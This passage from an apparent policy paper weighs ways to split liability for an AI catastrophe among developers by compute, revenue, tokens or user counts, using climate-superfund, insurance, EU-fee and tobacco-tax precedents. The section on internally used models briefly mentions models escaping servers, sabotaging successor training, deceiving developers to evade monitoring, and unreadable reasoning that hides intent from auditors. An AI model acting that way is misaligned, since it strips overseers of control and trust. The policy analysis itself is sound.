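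The choice matters less while the industry is growing quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a firm's compute has always quadrupled every year, the latest year makes up 75 percent of its total, even with no discount. If all firms grow at the same rate, their shares are the same for any δ. The incumbent and the newcomer get such different results because one of them didn't grow at all. Epoch AI expects the leading developers' growth may slow within a few years, once they use most of the world's AI chips. Older compute would then make up more of each firm's total, and the discount would matter more for firms with different histories.

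### Charging for past activity

In 2024, Vermont and New York passed "climate superfund" acts, which charge large fossil fuel companies for decades of past emissions to help pay for adapting to climate change. Vermont counts emissions from fuel that a company extracted or refined from 1995 through 2024, and New York counts from 2000 through 2024. Both laws apply only to companies whose fuel caused more than a billion metric tons of emissions in that time. New York set the total at $75 billion and divides it among the companies in proportion to their emissions, which is the same arithmetic as D × b_i / Σb.

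Each law counts every ton within its period equally. In the formula with decay, this means that δ is 1 inside the period and earlier tons count for nothing. Equal weighting makes sense for carbon dioxide because much of it stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a ton from 2000 and a ton from 2024 do similar damage, regardless of whose fuel they came from. With AI compute, both its age and whose it was matter. The laws are therefore a precedent for dividing a bill by past activity, but they don't support counting old compute in full.

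Both laws have faced challenges in federal court. The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute sued Vermont in December 2024, 22 states sued over New York's law in February 2025, and the US Justice Department sued both states that May. The challengers argue, among other things, that federal law governs emissions that cross state lines, and that it is unfair to charge companies for business that was legal at the time.

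The argument about federal emissions law has no direct counterpart for AI. The fairness argument applies, but only to computing done before a liability law existed. A legislature could avoid most of this problem by starting the count on the day the law takes effect. This would sacrifice little deterrence, since a firm can't reduce the computing it has already done. It would sacrifice some accuracy at first, especially for open-weight models already in circulation.

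### Choosing a measurement date

A firm that knows when its compute will be measured can arrange to have less of it then. The simplest rule would count each firm's chips on one day, such as December 31, and apply the result to any catastrophe in the following year. Suppose a firm rents a million H100s and its rivals have 4 million. By switching off 200,000 chips that day, it cuts its share from 20 to 16.7 percent. If the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe is 1 percent, this cuts the firm's expected liability by about $33 million, while a day's rent on the idle chips, at $2 an hour each, is $9.6 million.

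Counting chip hours over the whole year prevents that trick, because pausing for a day barely changes the total. But a firm can still postpone work. Suppose it would use 100 units this year and its rivals will use 400, and that everyone's compute quadruples next year. If it delays 50 units of training from December to January, its share for this year falls from 20 to 11 percent. Its share for next year rises only from 20 to 22 percent, because the same 50 units are a much smaller part of next year's total. In a fast-growing industry, a firm can therefore benefit from postponing work even if it eventually does all of it.

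The length of the measurement period can change a company's share even if nobody manipulates it. Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If its rivals together had spent a steady $15 billion a quarter, its share of spending would have been 23 percent over the first half and 40 percent in the third quarter. Capacity can also move between rivals in a single deal. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

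A better rule would count compute backward from the date of the catastrophe. Firms wouldn't know that date in advance, so they couldn't plan around it, though each could keep a running total and know its base on any given day. The law would still need to define the date of a catastrophe, since attackers may break into a power grid months before they shut it down. If the count covered exactly the last 12 months, a large training run would go from full weight to none on its first anniversary. Applying the discount monthly avoids that drop. With δ = 0.5, compute loses about 6 percent of its weight each month.

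## Revenue

Revenue avoids many of the counting problems of compute because companies already record it and outside accountants check it. Anthropic's October 2026 filing contains audited annual accounts, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, though its results for the first nine months of 2026 are unaudited. OpenAI also has an audited statement for 2025, which a journalist made public, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

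Another argument for dividing liability by revenue is that, in fairness, whoever earns the most from selling AI should pay the most when it does harm. Victims are also more likely to collect from a firm with money coming in.

Revenue is only a rough guide to a developer's ability to pay. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But at the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, and had raised $141.1 billion. A developer with no sales could pay a large bill if it had recently raised that much.

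### How guaranty associations divide a bill

Product liability insurers already charge by gross sales, but the closest precedent for sharing a bill by revenue is the state guaranty association. Friedman modeled shared residual liability on it. When an insurer fails, the association pays policyholders' claims up to a legal limit. It then charges the surviving insurers for whatever the failed company's assets don't cover, generally in proportion to the premiums each collected in the state for the same broad type of insurance.

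Suppose a failed car insurer leaves $60 million of unpaid claims in a state where the surviving insurers collect $4 billion in car premiums. An insurer that collects $200 million of those premiums pays 5 percent of the claims, or $3 million. Many states cap what an insurer pays in one year at 1 or 2 percent of its premiums. A 2 percent cap would be $4 million here, so the insurer would pay the full $3 million.

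A cap like that wouldn't work for an AI catastrophe. OpenAI expected revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 董 in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*. Adding Anthropic's $33.2 billion gives about $68 billion. If these two firms had to cover the $70 billion shortfall in the grid example, a 2 percent cap would limit their payments to $1.4 billion a year. At that level of revenue, they would need about 50 years to pay it off. Without a cap, they would owe more than the full $68 billion.

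Premiums are a better basis for dividing liability among insurers than revenue is among AI developers. An insurer charges more for a riskier policy, so its premiums roughly track the claims it expects. The price of an AI model depends mostly on what it can do, what it costs to run and what competitors charge.

### Gross and net sales

Developers sell much of their AI through cloud companies. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, which is called gross treatment. For some partner sales, OpenAI uses net treatment, recording only the part it receives.

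Both methods comply with American accounting rules. A company reports gross revenue if it is the "principal" in the sale, which depends largely on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about whether they are the principal. Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets prices and delivers the service.

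The cloud companies' cuts also differ. Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about 16 cents for each dollar of sales through them in 2025, according to a Reuters calculation cited in 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. OpenAI counts as revenue only its 20 percent cut of sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*.

Suppose customers spend $10 billion a year on each of two developers' models, half directly and half through a cloud company. Firm A keeps 84 percent of its cloud sales and Firm B keeps 20 percent.

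| Rule | A's base | B's base | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reports gross, B reports net | $10 billion | $6 billion | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Both report net | $9.2 billion | $6 billion | 60.5% | 39.5% |
| Both report gross | $10 billion | $10 billion | 50% | 50% |

Requiring developers to report net revenue hardly helps, because their shares of liability would then depend on their deals with cloud companies. A model's danger doesn't depend on which company sells it, so the law should count what customers pay. It should also count each sale only once, toward the model's developer. Otherwise, a sale of an OpenAI model through Microsoft could count as revenue for both companies.

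The choice matters for real firms too. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $50 billion by its own method in October 2026. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the widely reported figure of $70 billion was an attempt to match Anthropic's method. Anthropic had announced $65 billion in July. If the two firms divided a $100 billion bill using their own methods, Anthropic would pay about $57 billion. Using gross revenue for both, it would pay $48 billion. (The dates don't quite match, so this is only a rough comparison.)

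Switching to net revenue would change Anthropic's figure much less. A source familiar with its finances told Axios that the reduction would be 6 to 10 percent. An OpenAI memo put the overstatement at about $8 billion out of $30 billion, or 27 percent, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo*. The lower estimate looks more plausible because the fees that Reuters calculated for 2025, about $351 million, were 7.7 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

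OpenAI argued that its rival's revenue was smaller than it looked, but it would have a reason to argue the opposite if liability depended on revenue. Each firm would also want to report less revenue itself. Revenue has a safeguard against this that compute lacks, because a company trying to impress investors would find it awkward to give a court a much lower figure.

### Which revenue to count

A legislature also has to choose between AI revenue and all revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $350 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and Anthropic $4.59 billion. If the three companies split liability in proportion to these revenues, Alphabet would pay 95 percent. Alphabet could afford to pay more than the others, but its advertising sales don't make its AI more dangerous.

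Counting only AI revenue is easy for Anthropic, which earns money from metered use of its models and from subscriptions, and sells no advertising. For Google, someone has to decide how to divide a search page's revenue between the AI answer at the top and the ordinary links below it. A social media company may offer a free chatbot to keep people in its app, where they see advertisements outside the chatbot.

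Bundles cause a similar problem. Suppose an office software subscription costs $25 a month, an AI assistant costs $20, and the two together cost $30. Accountants would normally divide the $30 in proportion to the separate prices, which assigns $13.33 to the assistant. With 100 million subscribers, that is $16 billion of AI revenue a year. If the company stops selling the assistant separately, it can argue that the AI is worth only the extra $5 that subscribers pay for the bundle. That would cut its reported AI revenue to $6 billion, even though subscribers use the assistant just as much.

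Guaranty associations count only premiums from their own state, but for AI it makes more sense to count worldwide revenue, because someone attacking an American power grid could be a developer's customer anywhere in the world. If two firms each earn $40 billion worldwide, but the first earns $30 billion in the United States and the second earns $5 billion there, counting only American revenue would make the first pay 86 percent, even though the attacker could be a customer of either firm.

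The law should use the revenue a company records and ignore annualized figures. 董 reports that Anthropic's actual revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, though its annualized figure had passed $9 billion. The choice of year also matters. If Anthropic and OpenAI alone split the damages from a catastrophe at the end of 2026 in proportion to revenue, as each firm accounts for it, Anthropic would pay 26 percent based on 2025 revenue. Based on 2026 revenue, it would pay about 49 percent, even if it sold nothing after September and OpenAI met its forecast for the year.

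### Revenue tests in state law

California, New York and Illinois combine a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue test to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties.

- California's SB 53 applies its $500 million line to gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, counting affiliates, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.
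- New York's amended RAISE Act sets it at $500 million or more in the previous year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).
- The Illinois law of July 2026 uses more than $500 million in the preceding year, again with affiliates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

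These tests are weak evidence that revenue is a good proxy for danger. According to analyses for the California State Assembly, lawmakers added a revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller startups, then raised the threshold to address opponents' concerns.

Revenue can also lag well behind capability. Anthropic was already one of the leading developers in 2025, but it had taken in only $386 million in 2024. If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, Anthropic's own revenue would have been too low all year to trigger the law's heaviest duties.

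New York's law creates an AI oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. The department has long charged New York insurers for the cost of supervising them, in proportion to their premiums. It could use this as a model if it divided the AI office's costs among developers by revenue.

### Models that developers keep for themselves

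A developer that sells nothing pays nothing under a revenue base, however dangerous its work is. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised money in 2025 at a reported valuation of $32 billion without having a product. (Developers that give their models away have the same advantage.)

Revenue also doesn't reflect some of the danger from firms with large sales, because they use models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. A model might write the company's code, run experiments or help train its successor. For this work it may need access to internal systems that models serving customers can't reach, and it may not yet have the safeguards that the developer adds before release. It could escape from the company's servers, sabotage the next model's training or be stolen.

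California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. But a laboratory with no sales and no large affiliates doesn't count as a large developer, so it is exempt from this duty even if it uses its models only internally. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's list of safety incidents includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

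Some evidence supports this concern. California's governor cited escapes from testing environments, and Anthropic's monitoring system blocked roughly 20,000 or more agent decisions in August 2026. Many of those decisions may have been harmless mistakes, and neither example shows how likely a catastrophe is. But under a revenue base, all of this activity would count as free of danger unless it happened to coincide with sales.

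Dividing liability by revenue would also reward firms for not releasing their strongest models, though probably not by enough to matter. Suppose a developer has $20 billion of the liable firms' $100 billion in revenue, and releasing a new model would bring in another $10 billion. Its share would rise from 20 to 27 percent. If a $100 billion catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, that increase adds about $73 million to the developer's expected yearly liability, less than 1 percent of the new revenue. The bigger problem is that the developer's share doesn't rise if it keeps the model and uses it carelessly.

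### Expensive safe models and cheap careless ones

Revenue is price times quantity, so a developer that charges more pays a larger share of the liability for the same amount of use. Suppose two firms each serve a quadrillion tokens a year. Firm A charges $10 per million tokens and monitors its customers closely. Firm B charges $1 and doesn't monitor them, which makes its model five times as dangerous per token. A's revenue is $10 billion and B's is $1 billion, so A pays 91 percent of the liability. If they split it in proportion to danger, A would pay 17 percent.

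If A adds another safeguard, raises its price to $12 to cover the cost, and keeps its customers, its share of the liability rises to 92 percent. Dividing liability by revenue can therefore penalize a developer for taking more care.

More capable models usually cost more per token and can do more damage, so revenue might track danger better than a plain count of tokens if firms had similar safeguards and costs. But competition drives down the price of a given capability. If a firm halves its price and sells twice as many tokens from the same model, its revenue stays the same while the opportunities for misuse double.

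### How firms could shrink their revenue

If a $100 billion catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and the industry's annual revenue is $100 billion, dividing liability by revenue works roughly like a 1 percent tax on sales. A firm wouldn't turn away customers to avoid that tax, but it might well reorganize its sales on paper.

Taxes on digital services give some idea of how dividing liability by revenue might work. Since 2020, Britain has charged large companies 2 percent of their revenue from British users of search engines, social media and online marketplaces. Governments turned to such taxes partly because multinational groups could move their profits to low-tax countries through transfer pricing, the setting of prices for sales between companies in the same group. Sales to outside customers are harder to move, which is a good reason to base liability on revenue rather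 than profit.

The trick still works if the law counts the revenue of only one company in a group. A developer could sell access to its model to a sister company for $1 billion, and the sister company could resell it to customers for $10 billion. Counting only the developer's sales would miss nine-tenths of what customers paid, so the law has to count the group's sales to outsiders.

The British tax covers the commissions Amazon earns from other sellers on its marketplace, but not Amazon's sales of its own goods. It would be hard to write an AI law without a similar boundary. An AI developer could stop selling access to a model for some purpose and instead sell the finished work, such as software or a drug design. Whether that income counted as AI revenue would depend on the wording of the law.

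Developers can also move revenue through partnerships. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by mid-2026, and it resells Anthropic's models and supplies its computing. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. If a developer and a cloud company with such a partnership each charged the other $2 billion less, neither would gain or lose money, but under a law that counts net revenue, the developer's counted revenue would fall by $2 billion. If the developer started with $20 billion of the industry's $100 billion, its share would drop from 20 to 18.4 percent, saving it about $16 million a year in expected liability. The law can prevent this by counting what customers pay. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each cloud partner or earns through each, so outsiders currently have no good way to check for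 such arrangements.

A developer could also give a startup access to its models in exchange for shares. American accounting rules generally count shares received from a customer as revenue at their fair value, but the fair value of a young private company's shares is partly guesswork.

Delaying sales is harder when customers pay by use. Much of Anthropic's revenue depends on when customers use its models (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*, 2026), so delaying an invoice doesn't by itself delay the revenue. A developer could offer free use in December and charge more in January. As with compute, this helps the developer when the industry is growing.

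Governments may object to dividing liability by revenue if their own companies would pay most of it. The US Trade Representative concluded in 2019 that France's 3 percent digital services tax discriminated against American companies, and criticized it for taxing revenue instead of income. In 2025 Canada agreed to drop its own digital services tax to restart trade talks with the United States.

Developers might also pass the cost on. Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2 percent after the tax began, and Google added 2 percent to the price of advertisements shown in Britain. If AI developers did the same with a liability charge based on revenue, a careful firm and a careless one would raise their prices by the same percentage, so customers would have no new reason to choose the careful one.

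## Tokens served and user counts

Miles driven are a natural measure of the risk a driver creates, because each mile is another chance of an accident. Tokens served and user counts are similar measures for AI. If every request to a model carries the same small chance of leading to a catastrophe, a developer that handles twice as many requests creates twice as much risk.

Dividing liability by usage fits accidents with AI agents fairly well. An agent working on a company's computers can make a destructive mistake on any task, so more tasks mean more mistakes. Misuse by customers also tends to grow with use, since a more widely used product reaches more people who want to do harm.

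Some precautions lower both counts. A developer that closes suspicious accounts or withdraws a risky model has fewer users and serves fewer tokens, but its training compute stays the same. The effect is usually tiny because very few customers are dangerous.

Usage is a poor guide to several other dangers. A thief who steals a model's parameters gets the same thing whether the model has a thousand customers or a billion. A model can also do damage during development or internal use, before it has any outside users.

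Usage is also a poor measure of responsibility for attacks by skilled people, because attackers choose the model most likely to help them, whereas drivers don't choose the car most likely to crash. Suppose 100 people have both the skill and the intent to bring down a power grid. One developer has a billion users, refuses dangerous requests and monitors its customers. A second has 10 million users and does neither, so 90 of the 100 attackers use its model. If the law divides liability by user counts, the second developer pays about 1 percent of the damages.

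Token and user counts are poor bases for dividing liability because they don't measure how much danger a developer poses. Planning an attack and writing the code for it might take 100 million tokens. A developer that serves a quadrillion tokens a month handles ten million times as many, so stopping the attacker would barely change its token count. If the developer gained another 100 million users who wanted recipes and homework help, both counts would rise, but the danger would hardly increase because the few skilled attackers could already open accounts.

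### Which tokens to count

A law that used tokens would have to define them. Developers use four terms:

- Input tokens are everything the model reads, such as the user's question, attached documents and the conversation so far.
- Output tokens are everything the model writes.
- Cached tokens are input tokens that the developer has already processed once. It stores the intermediate results and reuses them, which is cheaper than processing the text again.
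- Hidden reasoning tokens are output tokens that the model writes while it works out an answer. The user usually pays for them but sees at most a summary.

The definition matters most for agents, because an agent repeatedly rereads its own work. For example, an agent might fix a software bug in 50 steps, starting with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step it reads everything so far and then writes 1,000 tokens, of which 800 are hidden reasoning.

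| What the law counts | Tokens for the same task |
|---|---|
| All input and output | 2,275,000 |
| All output, and input that isn't cached | 119,000 |
| All output | 50,000 |
| Output that the user sees | 10,000 |

A chatbot answering one short question would use almost no cached tokens, so a law that counts cached tokens shifts liability toward developers whose customers mostly run agents. Agents may well be more dangerous than chatbots, but 2.1 million rereadings of old text are not a sensible measure of the difference in danger.

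Counting all output, including hidden reasoning, seems the best of the four rules. A model does harm through what it writes, and longer reasoning lets it solve harder problems. One drawback is that charging for written reasoning gives firms a small extra reason to have models reason in a form that people can't read, which would keep developers and auditors from searching it for signs of bad intentions. As with company compute, the law should leave out the output of separate models that only check for misuse.

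Developers also decide for themselves how to cut text into tokens, using a program called a tokenizer. One tokenizer might treat "unbelievable" as a single token, while another splits it into three. Suppose two firms process exactly the same text and each counts 50 trillion tokens. One then adopts a tokenizer that produces 30 percent more tokens. Its count rises to 65 trillion and its share becomes

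65 / (65 + 50) ≈ 56.5 percent

On a $100 billion bill, the new tokenizer costs the firm $6.5 billion, although the danger each firm poses has not changed. A firm would more likely adopt a tokenizer with longer tokens to reduce its count.

The law could avoid this by counting characters of text, or an auditor could run the same sample documents through every firm's tokenizer and work out a conversion rate. Neither method works for images, sound or video, which developers convert into tokens at rates they choose.

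### Small models and frontier models

A small model that sorts customer emails and a frontier model that can break into computer networks both produce tokens. Counting their tokens equally makes little sense, because a million tokens from the small model might be nearly harmless.

Counting every token equally also puts the heaviest burden, relative to price, on the cheapest models. If the industry serves 10 quadrillion tokens a month and there is a 1 percent chance each year of a $100 billion catastrophe, the expected damages are $1 billion a year, or about 0.8 cents per million tokens. That is about 8 percent of the price of a small model that sells for 10 cents per million tokens, but less than 0.1 percent of the price of a frontier model that sells for $10.

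A legislature could instead give each model a weight:

b = Σ w_m × t_m

where t_m is the number of tokens the firm serves with model m and w_m is that model's weight. Suppose Firm A serves 90 trillion tokens with a small model and 10 trillion with a frontier model. Firm B serves 10 trillion with a small model and 40 trillion with a frontier model. If the small models have a weight of 1, the shares depend on the weight of the frontier models:

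| Weight of a frontier token | Firm A's share | Firm B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 26% | 74% |
| 100 | 21% | 79% |

The law would have to set a weight for each model's tokens. If the weight is the price per token, the base is revenue from tokens, and if it is the number of operations per token, the base is the compute used to run models. Ideally, the weight would be the danger per token, including the effect of safeguards, but a regulator who could measure that could use it to divide liability directly, without a proxy.

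A more realistic system would have independent testers sort models into a few classes according to how much they can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and how often they refuse to. They would have to test every new model and every significant change to its safeguards. Even crude weights for the classes, such as 5 or 20, would probably be more accurate than counting all tokens equally and, unlike the other rules, would reward a developer for improving its safeguards. The system would also need logs showing which model answered each request, since some products switch between models automatically.

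### What developers disclose

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in February 2026 that Google's models were processing more than 10 billion tokens a minute through its application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests directly to a model. That rate comes to more than 430 trillion tokens a month.

For the previous quarter, Pichai reported API use of 7 billion tokens a minute, or about 300 trillion a month, and a total of more than 1.3 quadrillion a month across all of Google's products. A law that counted only API use would therefore have missed more than three-quarters of Google's tokens.

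Companies publish these numbers mainly to show growth, and the numbers don't separate input from output or small models from large ones. Outside services such as OpenRouter publish counts too, but only for the requests that pass through them.

An auditor with access to a developer's records could measure usage more accurately. Developers meter tokens to bill API customers, who would notice if they were overcharged. Use of free chatbots and of AI features inside other products needs more checking, because nobody receives a bill for it.

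### Counting users

Monthly active users are the people or accounts that use a product at least once in a month, and weekly active users are the same count over a week. OpenAI usually publishes weekly figures for ChatGPT, while Google publishes monthly figures for its Gemini app.

Weekly and monthly user counts can differ a lot. If 100 million people use a chatbot every week and another 300 million use it once a month, it has 400 million monthly users but only about 170 million in a typical week. If two developers both had this pattern of use, but one reported weekly users and the other monthly users, the first would pay 30 percent of a bill split by user count and the second 70 percent. A law can easily prevent this by requiring all developers to count users over the same period.

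Deciding who counts as a user is much harder. A company that buys a chatbot for 50,000 employees might count as one user or as 50,000. A startup might use one API account to build an app for 10 million people, and the model's developer may not know how many people use the app. Suppose Firm A runs a chatbot with 500 million users, while Firm B sells API access to 300,000 businesses whose products reach 500 million people. Firm B pays 0.06 percent of the damages if each business counts as one user, and half if the people using those products are counted instead.

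Counting everyone would require each business to report its own users to the developer. Someone who uses ten apps built on the same model would then count ten times, unless the businesses shared enough personal information to show that these were the same person.

Agents further weaken the link between the number of users and danger. One engineer can leave 500 agents running overnight, and a company can have software start new agents whenever an email arrives, with no person involved. The engineer and someone who asks for one recipe a month each count as one user, but a token count would at least show that the engineer uses far more.

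### Europe's fee based on user numbers

The European Union already divides the cost of supervising large online services among technology companies by user numbers. Under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, the European Commission supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and charges the companies that run them.

The formula appears in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023). A service with 45 to 54.9 million users has a coefficient of 1, which rises by 0.2 for each further 10 million users. The service's share of the bill is its coefficient divided by the sum of all services' coefficients, adjusted if the Commission supervised it for only part of the year.

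On August 31, 2026, the Commission brought an AI product under these rules by designating ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, compared with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing. The resulting coefficients are 3.2 for ChatGPT, 7.2 for Google Search and 2.4 for Bing. If only these three services split a bill, ChatGPT's share would be 25 percent.

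But *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the 159.1 million are only the people who use ChatGPT to search the web, a fraction of its European users. If the full number were 250 million, ChatGPT's coefficient would be 5 and its share would be 34 percent. Counting only search users would make no sense in a law about catastrophes, since someone who asks ChatGPT to write malicious code may not need the web. Rijo notes that the Commission publishes the companies' own figures and reserves judgment on how they calculated them.

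The law also caps each company's payment at 0.05 percent of its group's worldwide profit in the previous year. The other companies cover any shortfall in proportion to their users, up to their own caps. A company whose group made a loss that year therefore pays nothing, however many users it has.

This changed the result considerably in the first year. The Commission needed €45.2 million, and under its preliminary calculations, Amazon and X would pay nothing because they had lost money in 2022, according to Bloomberg News' *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023). Alphabet and Meta would together pay about €31 million. Snap, which owns Snapchat, confirmed that it would pay nothing. Meta complained that companies with many users, even those that took more work to regulate, could leave others to pay a disproportionate amount, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported.

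A limit based on profit would be a serious mistake in a law on AI catastrophes. If Anthropic ended 2026 with a net loss, it would pay nothing toward the damage from a catastrophe in 2027, despite its large cash reserves. A limit for firms that can't pay should also consider their assets.

### The court cases over user numbers

For the first fee, the Commission used estimates of user numbers from two data companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and applied the same method to every service. It didn't rely on the service providers' own numbers because they had used different methods and some claimed that their data were confidential. TikTok and Meta sued the Commission.

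In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union rejected TikTok's argument that the Commission should have used the numbers that companies had reported. It held that the Commission had good reason to use a common method, because a fee of this kind depends on how large each service is relative to the others. Liability shares based on user counts also depend on relative size. If an estimate overstates every firm's users by 20 percent, nobody's share changes, but if it overstates only one firm's, that firm overpays.

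The Commission still lost because it had described the method in an annex to each company's fee decision. The judges ruled that a method so essential to the fee belonged in a delegated act, a type of regulation that national experts discuss beforehand and that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. They annulled TikTok's fee decision for 2023, and Meta's on the same day for the same reason (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025).

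The companies didn't get their money back immediately, because the court kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final while the Commission corrected its procedure. The court did not decide whether the outside estimates were a fair way to measure users, as the regulatory news service MLex pointed out.

The Commission appealed the Meta ruling rather than adopting a proper counting method. It filed the appeal on November 20, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. By February 2026, it had made the counting method a lower priority, Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*.

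Meanwhile the European Commission kept charging the fee, and the companies paid all of the €54.8 million due for 2025 on time, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). But by the end of March 2026 there were eleven court cases over the fees, including the two appeals. Google, Amazon, the clothing retailer Zalando and the adult site Stripchat had joined the challengers. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) describes how the newer complaints challenge both the user numbers and the use of a whole group's profits to set the fee's limit.

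These companies were fighting over small sums. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024. A $100 billion bill for an AI catastrophe would be more than a thousand times the whole industry's yearly fee, so firms would have far more reason to sue. A legislature that wants to base liability shares on tokens or users should put the counting method in the statute before anyone knows who will gain from it.

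The fee shows that dividing a bill according to user numbers can work when the sums are modest. The Commission collected the fee every year, even while the method was in dispute.

### Open-weight models

When other people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer can't count the tokens or the users. The fourth developer in the grid attack therefore has a base of zero under either measure, unless it also runs a service.

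Developers can escape liability under this measure by publishing their models. Suppose a firm serves 20 percent of the industry's tokens and then publishes its model, so that cloud companies can run it for the same customers. The firm's share falls to zero, but its model has probably become more dangerous, because anyone can now remove the refusal training and run it without monitoring.

Download counts are a poor substitute for counts of tokens or users. Hugging Face, a website where many developers publish their models, shows how often people have downloaded each one. But a cloud company can download a model once and use it to serve trillions of tokens, while a student's test program can download the same model a thousand times and barely use it. People also copy models to other sites and publish modified versions, whose downloads may not count toward the original. A model downloaded three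 years ago may still be in use or may have been deleted.

Download counts are also easy to manipulate. A rival could write a program that downloads a developer's model a million times, which would raise that developer's share of liability. The developer could lower its share by moving the model to a file-sharing network where nobody counts downloads.

A better approach would require cloud companies to report how many tokens they serve with each open-weight model, and would assign those tokens to the model's developer. In the example above, the firm's share would then stay near 20 percent. The law could instead make the cloud companies liable for those tokens, since they can monitor their customers and the developer can't. It shouldn't assign the full number of tokens to both the cloud company and the developer, because the model's tokens would then be counted twice, while those of a model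 run by its own developer would be counted once.

Reports from cloud companies still leave out private computers, where an attacker who wants to avoid monitoring would run a model. A regulator could add an estimate of private use, but this would be little more than a guess. Training compute doesn't have this gap, because the developer knows the amount before releasing the model. A law based on tokens might therefore need a separate rule for open-weight models that uses training compute, and someone would have to decide how many tokens a unit of compute should count as.

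### Changing the label to pay less

When similar products carry different charges, companies have a reason to relabel them, as American tobacco taxes show. In 2009, Congress raised the federal tax on roll-your-own tobacco, which people use to make cigarettes, to $24.78 a pound, but raised the tax on pipe tobacco to only $2.83. The law distinguished the two by appearance, type, packaging and labeling, without any physical test.

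Manufacturers began selling roll-your-own tobacco, largely unchanged, as pipe tobacco. One expert recalled that the labels seemed to change "overnight", according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Tobacco Taxes* (2025). An earlier edition of *Tobacco Taxes* reports that monthly sales of pipe tobacco rose from about 240,000 pounds in January 2009 to more than 3 million in September 2011, while those of roll-your-own tobacco fell from about 2 million to 315,000. Roll-your-own tobacco's share of the combined market fell from 78 percent in 2008 to 5 percent in 2024.

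Cigars are classified by a physical test, but manufacturers got around that too. A cigar counts as small if a thousand of them weigh 3 pounds or less. The tax on a thousand cigars that sell for $50 is $50.33 if they are small and $26.38 if they are large, so manufacturers had a reason to add a little weight. Large cigars went from about half of the market to 98 percent.

McGinnis reported for Reuters in *Tobacco tax law cost U.S. billions in revenue* that all three tobacco manufacturers that agreed to talk to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) said they had switched to pipe tobacco to stay competitive. GAO estimated that the government lost between $2.6 billion and $3.7 billion in revenue from April 2009 to February 2014. In 2012, GAO had recommended that Congress consider equal tax rates, but Congress still hadn't equalized them by July 2025.

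An AI developer could change its labels even more cheaply, because it wouldn't have to print new packages. If cached tokens were exempt, it could reorganize its software to count more input as cached. If frontier models had a weight of 20 and smaller ones a weight of 1, it could shrink a frontier model to just below the threshold, much as cigar makers made their cigars heavier to get just above one.

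GAO's remedy of equal rates would work for cached and uncached input, since they do the same job for the user, but not for small and frontier models, which differ in danger. A model's weight could instead rise gradually with its test results, rather than jump from 1 to 20, so that trimming the model slightly would lower its developer's share of liability only slightly.

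## Splitting companies and moving training abroad

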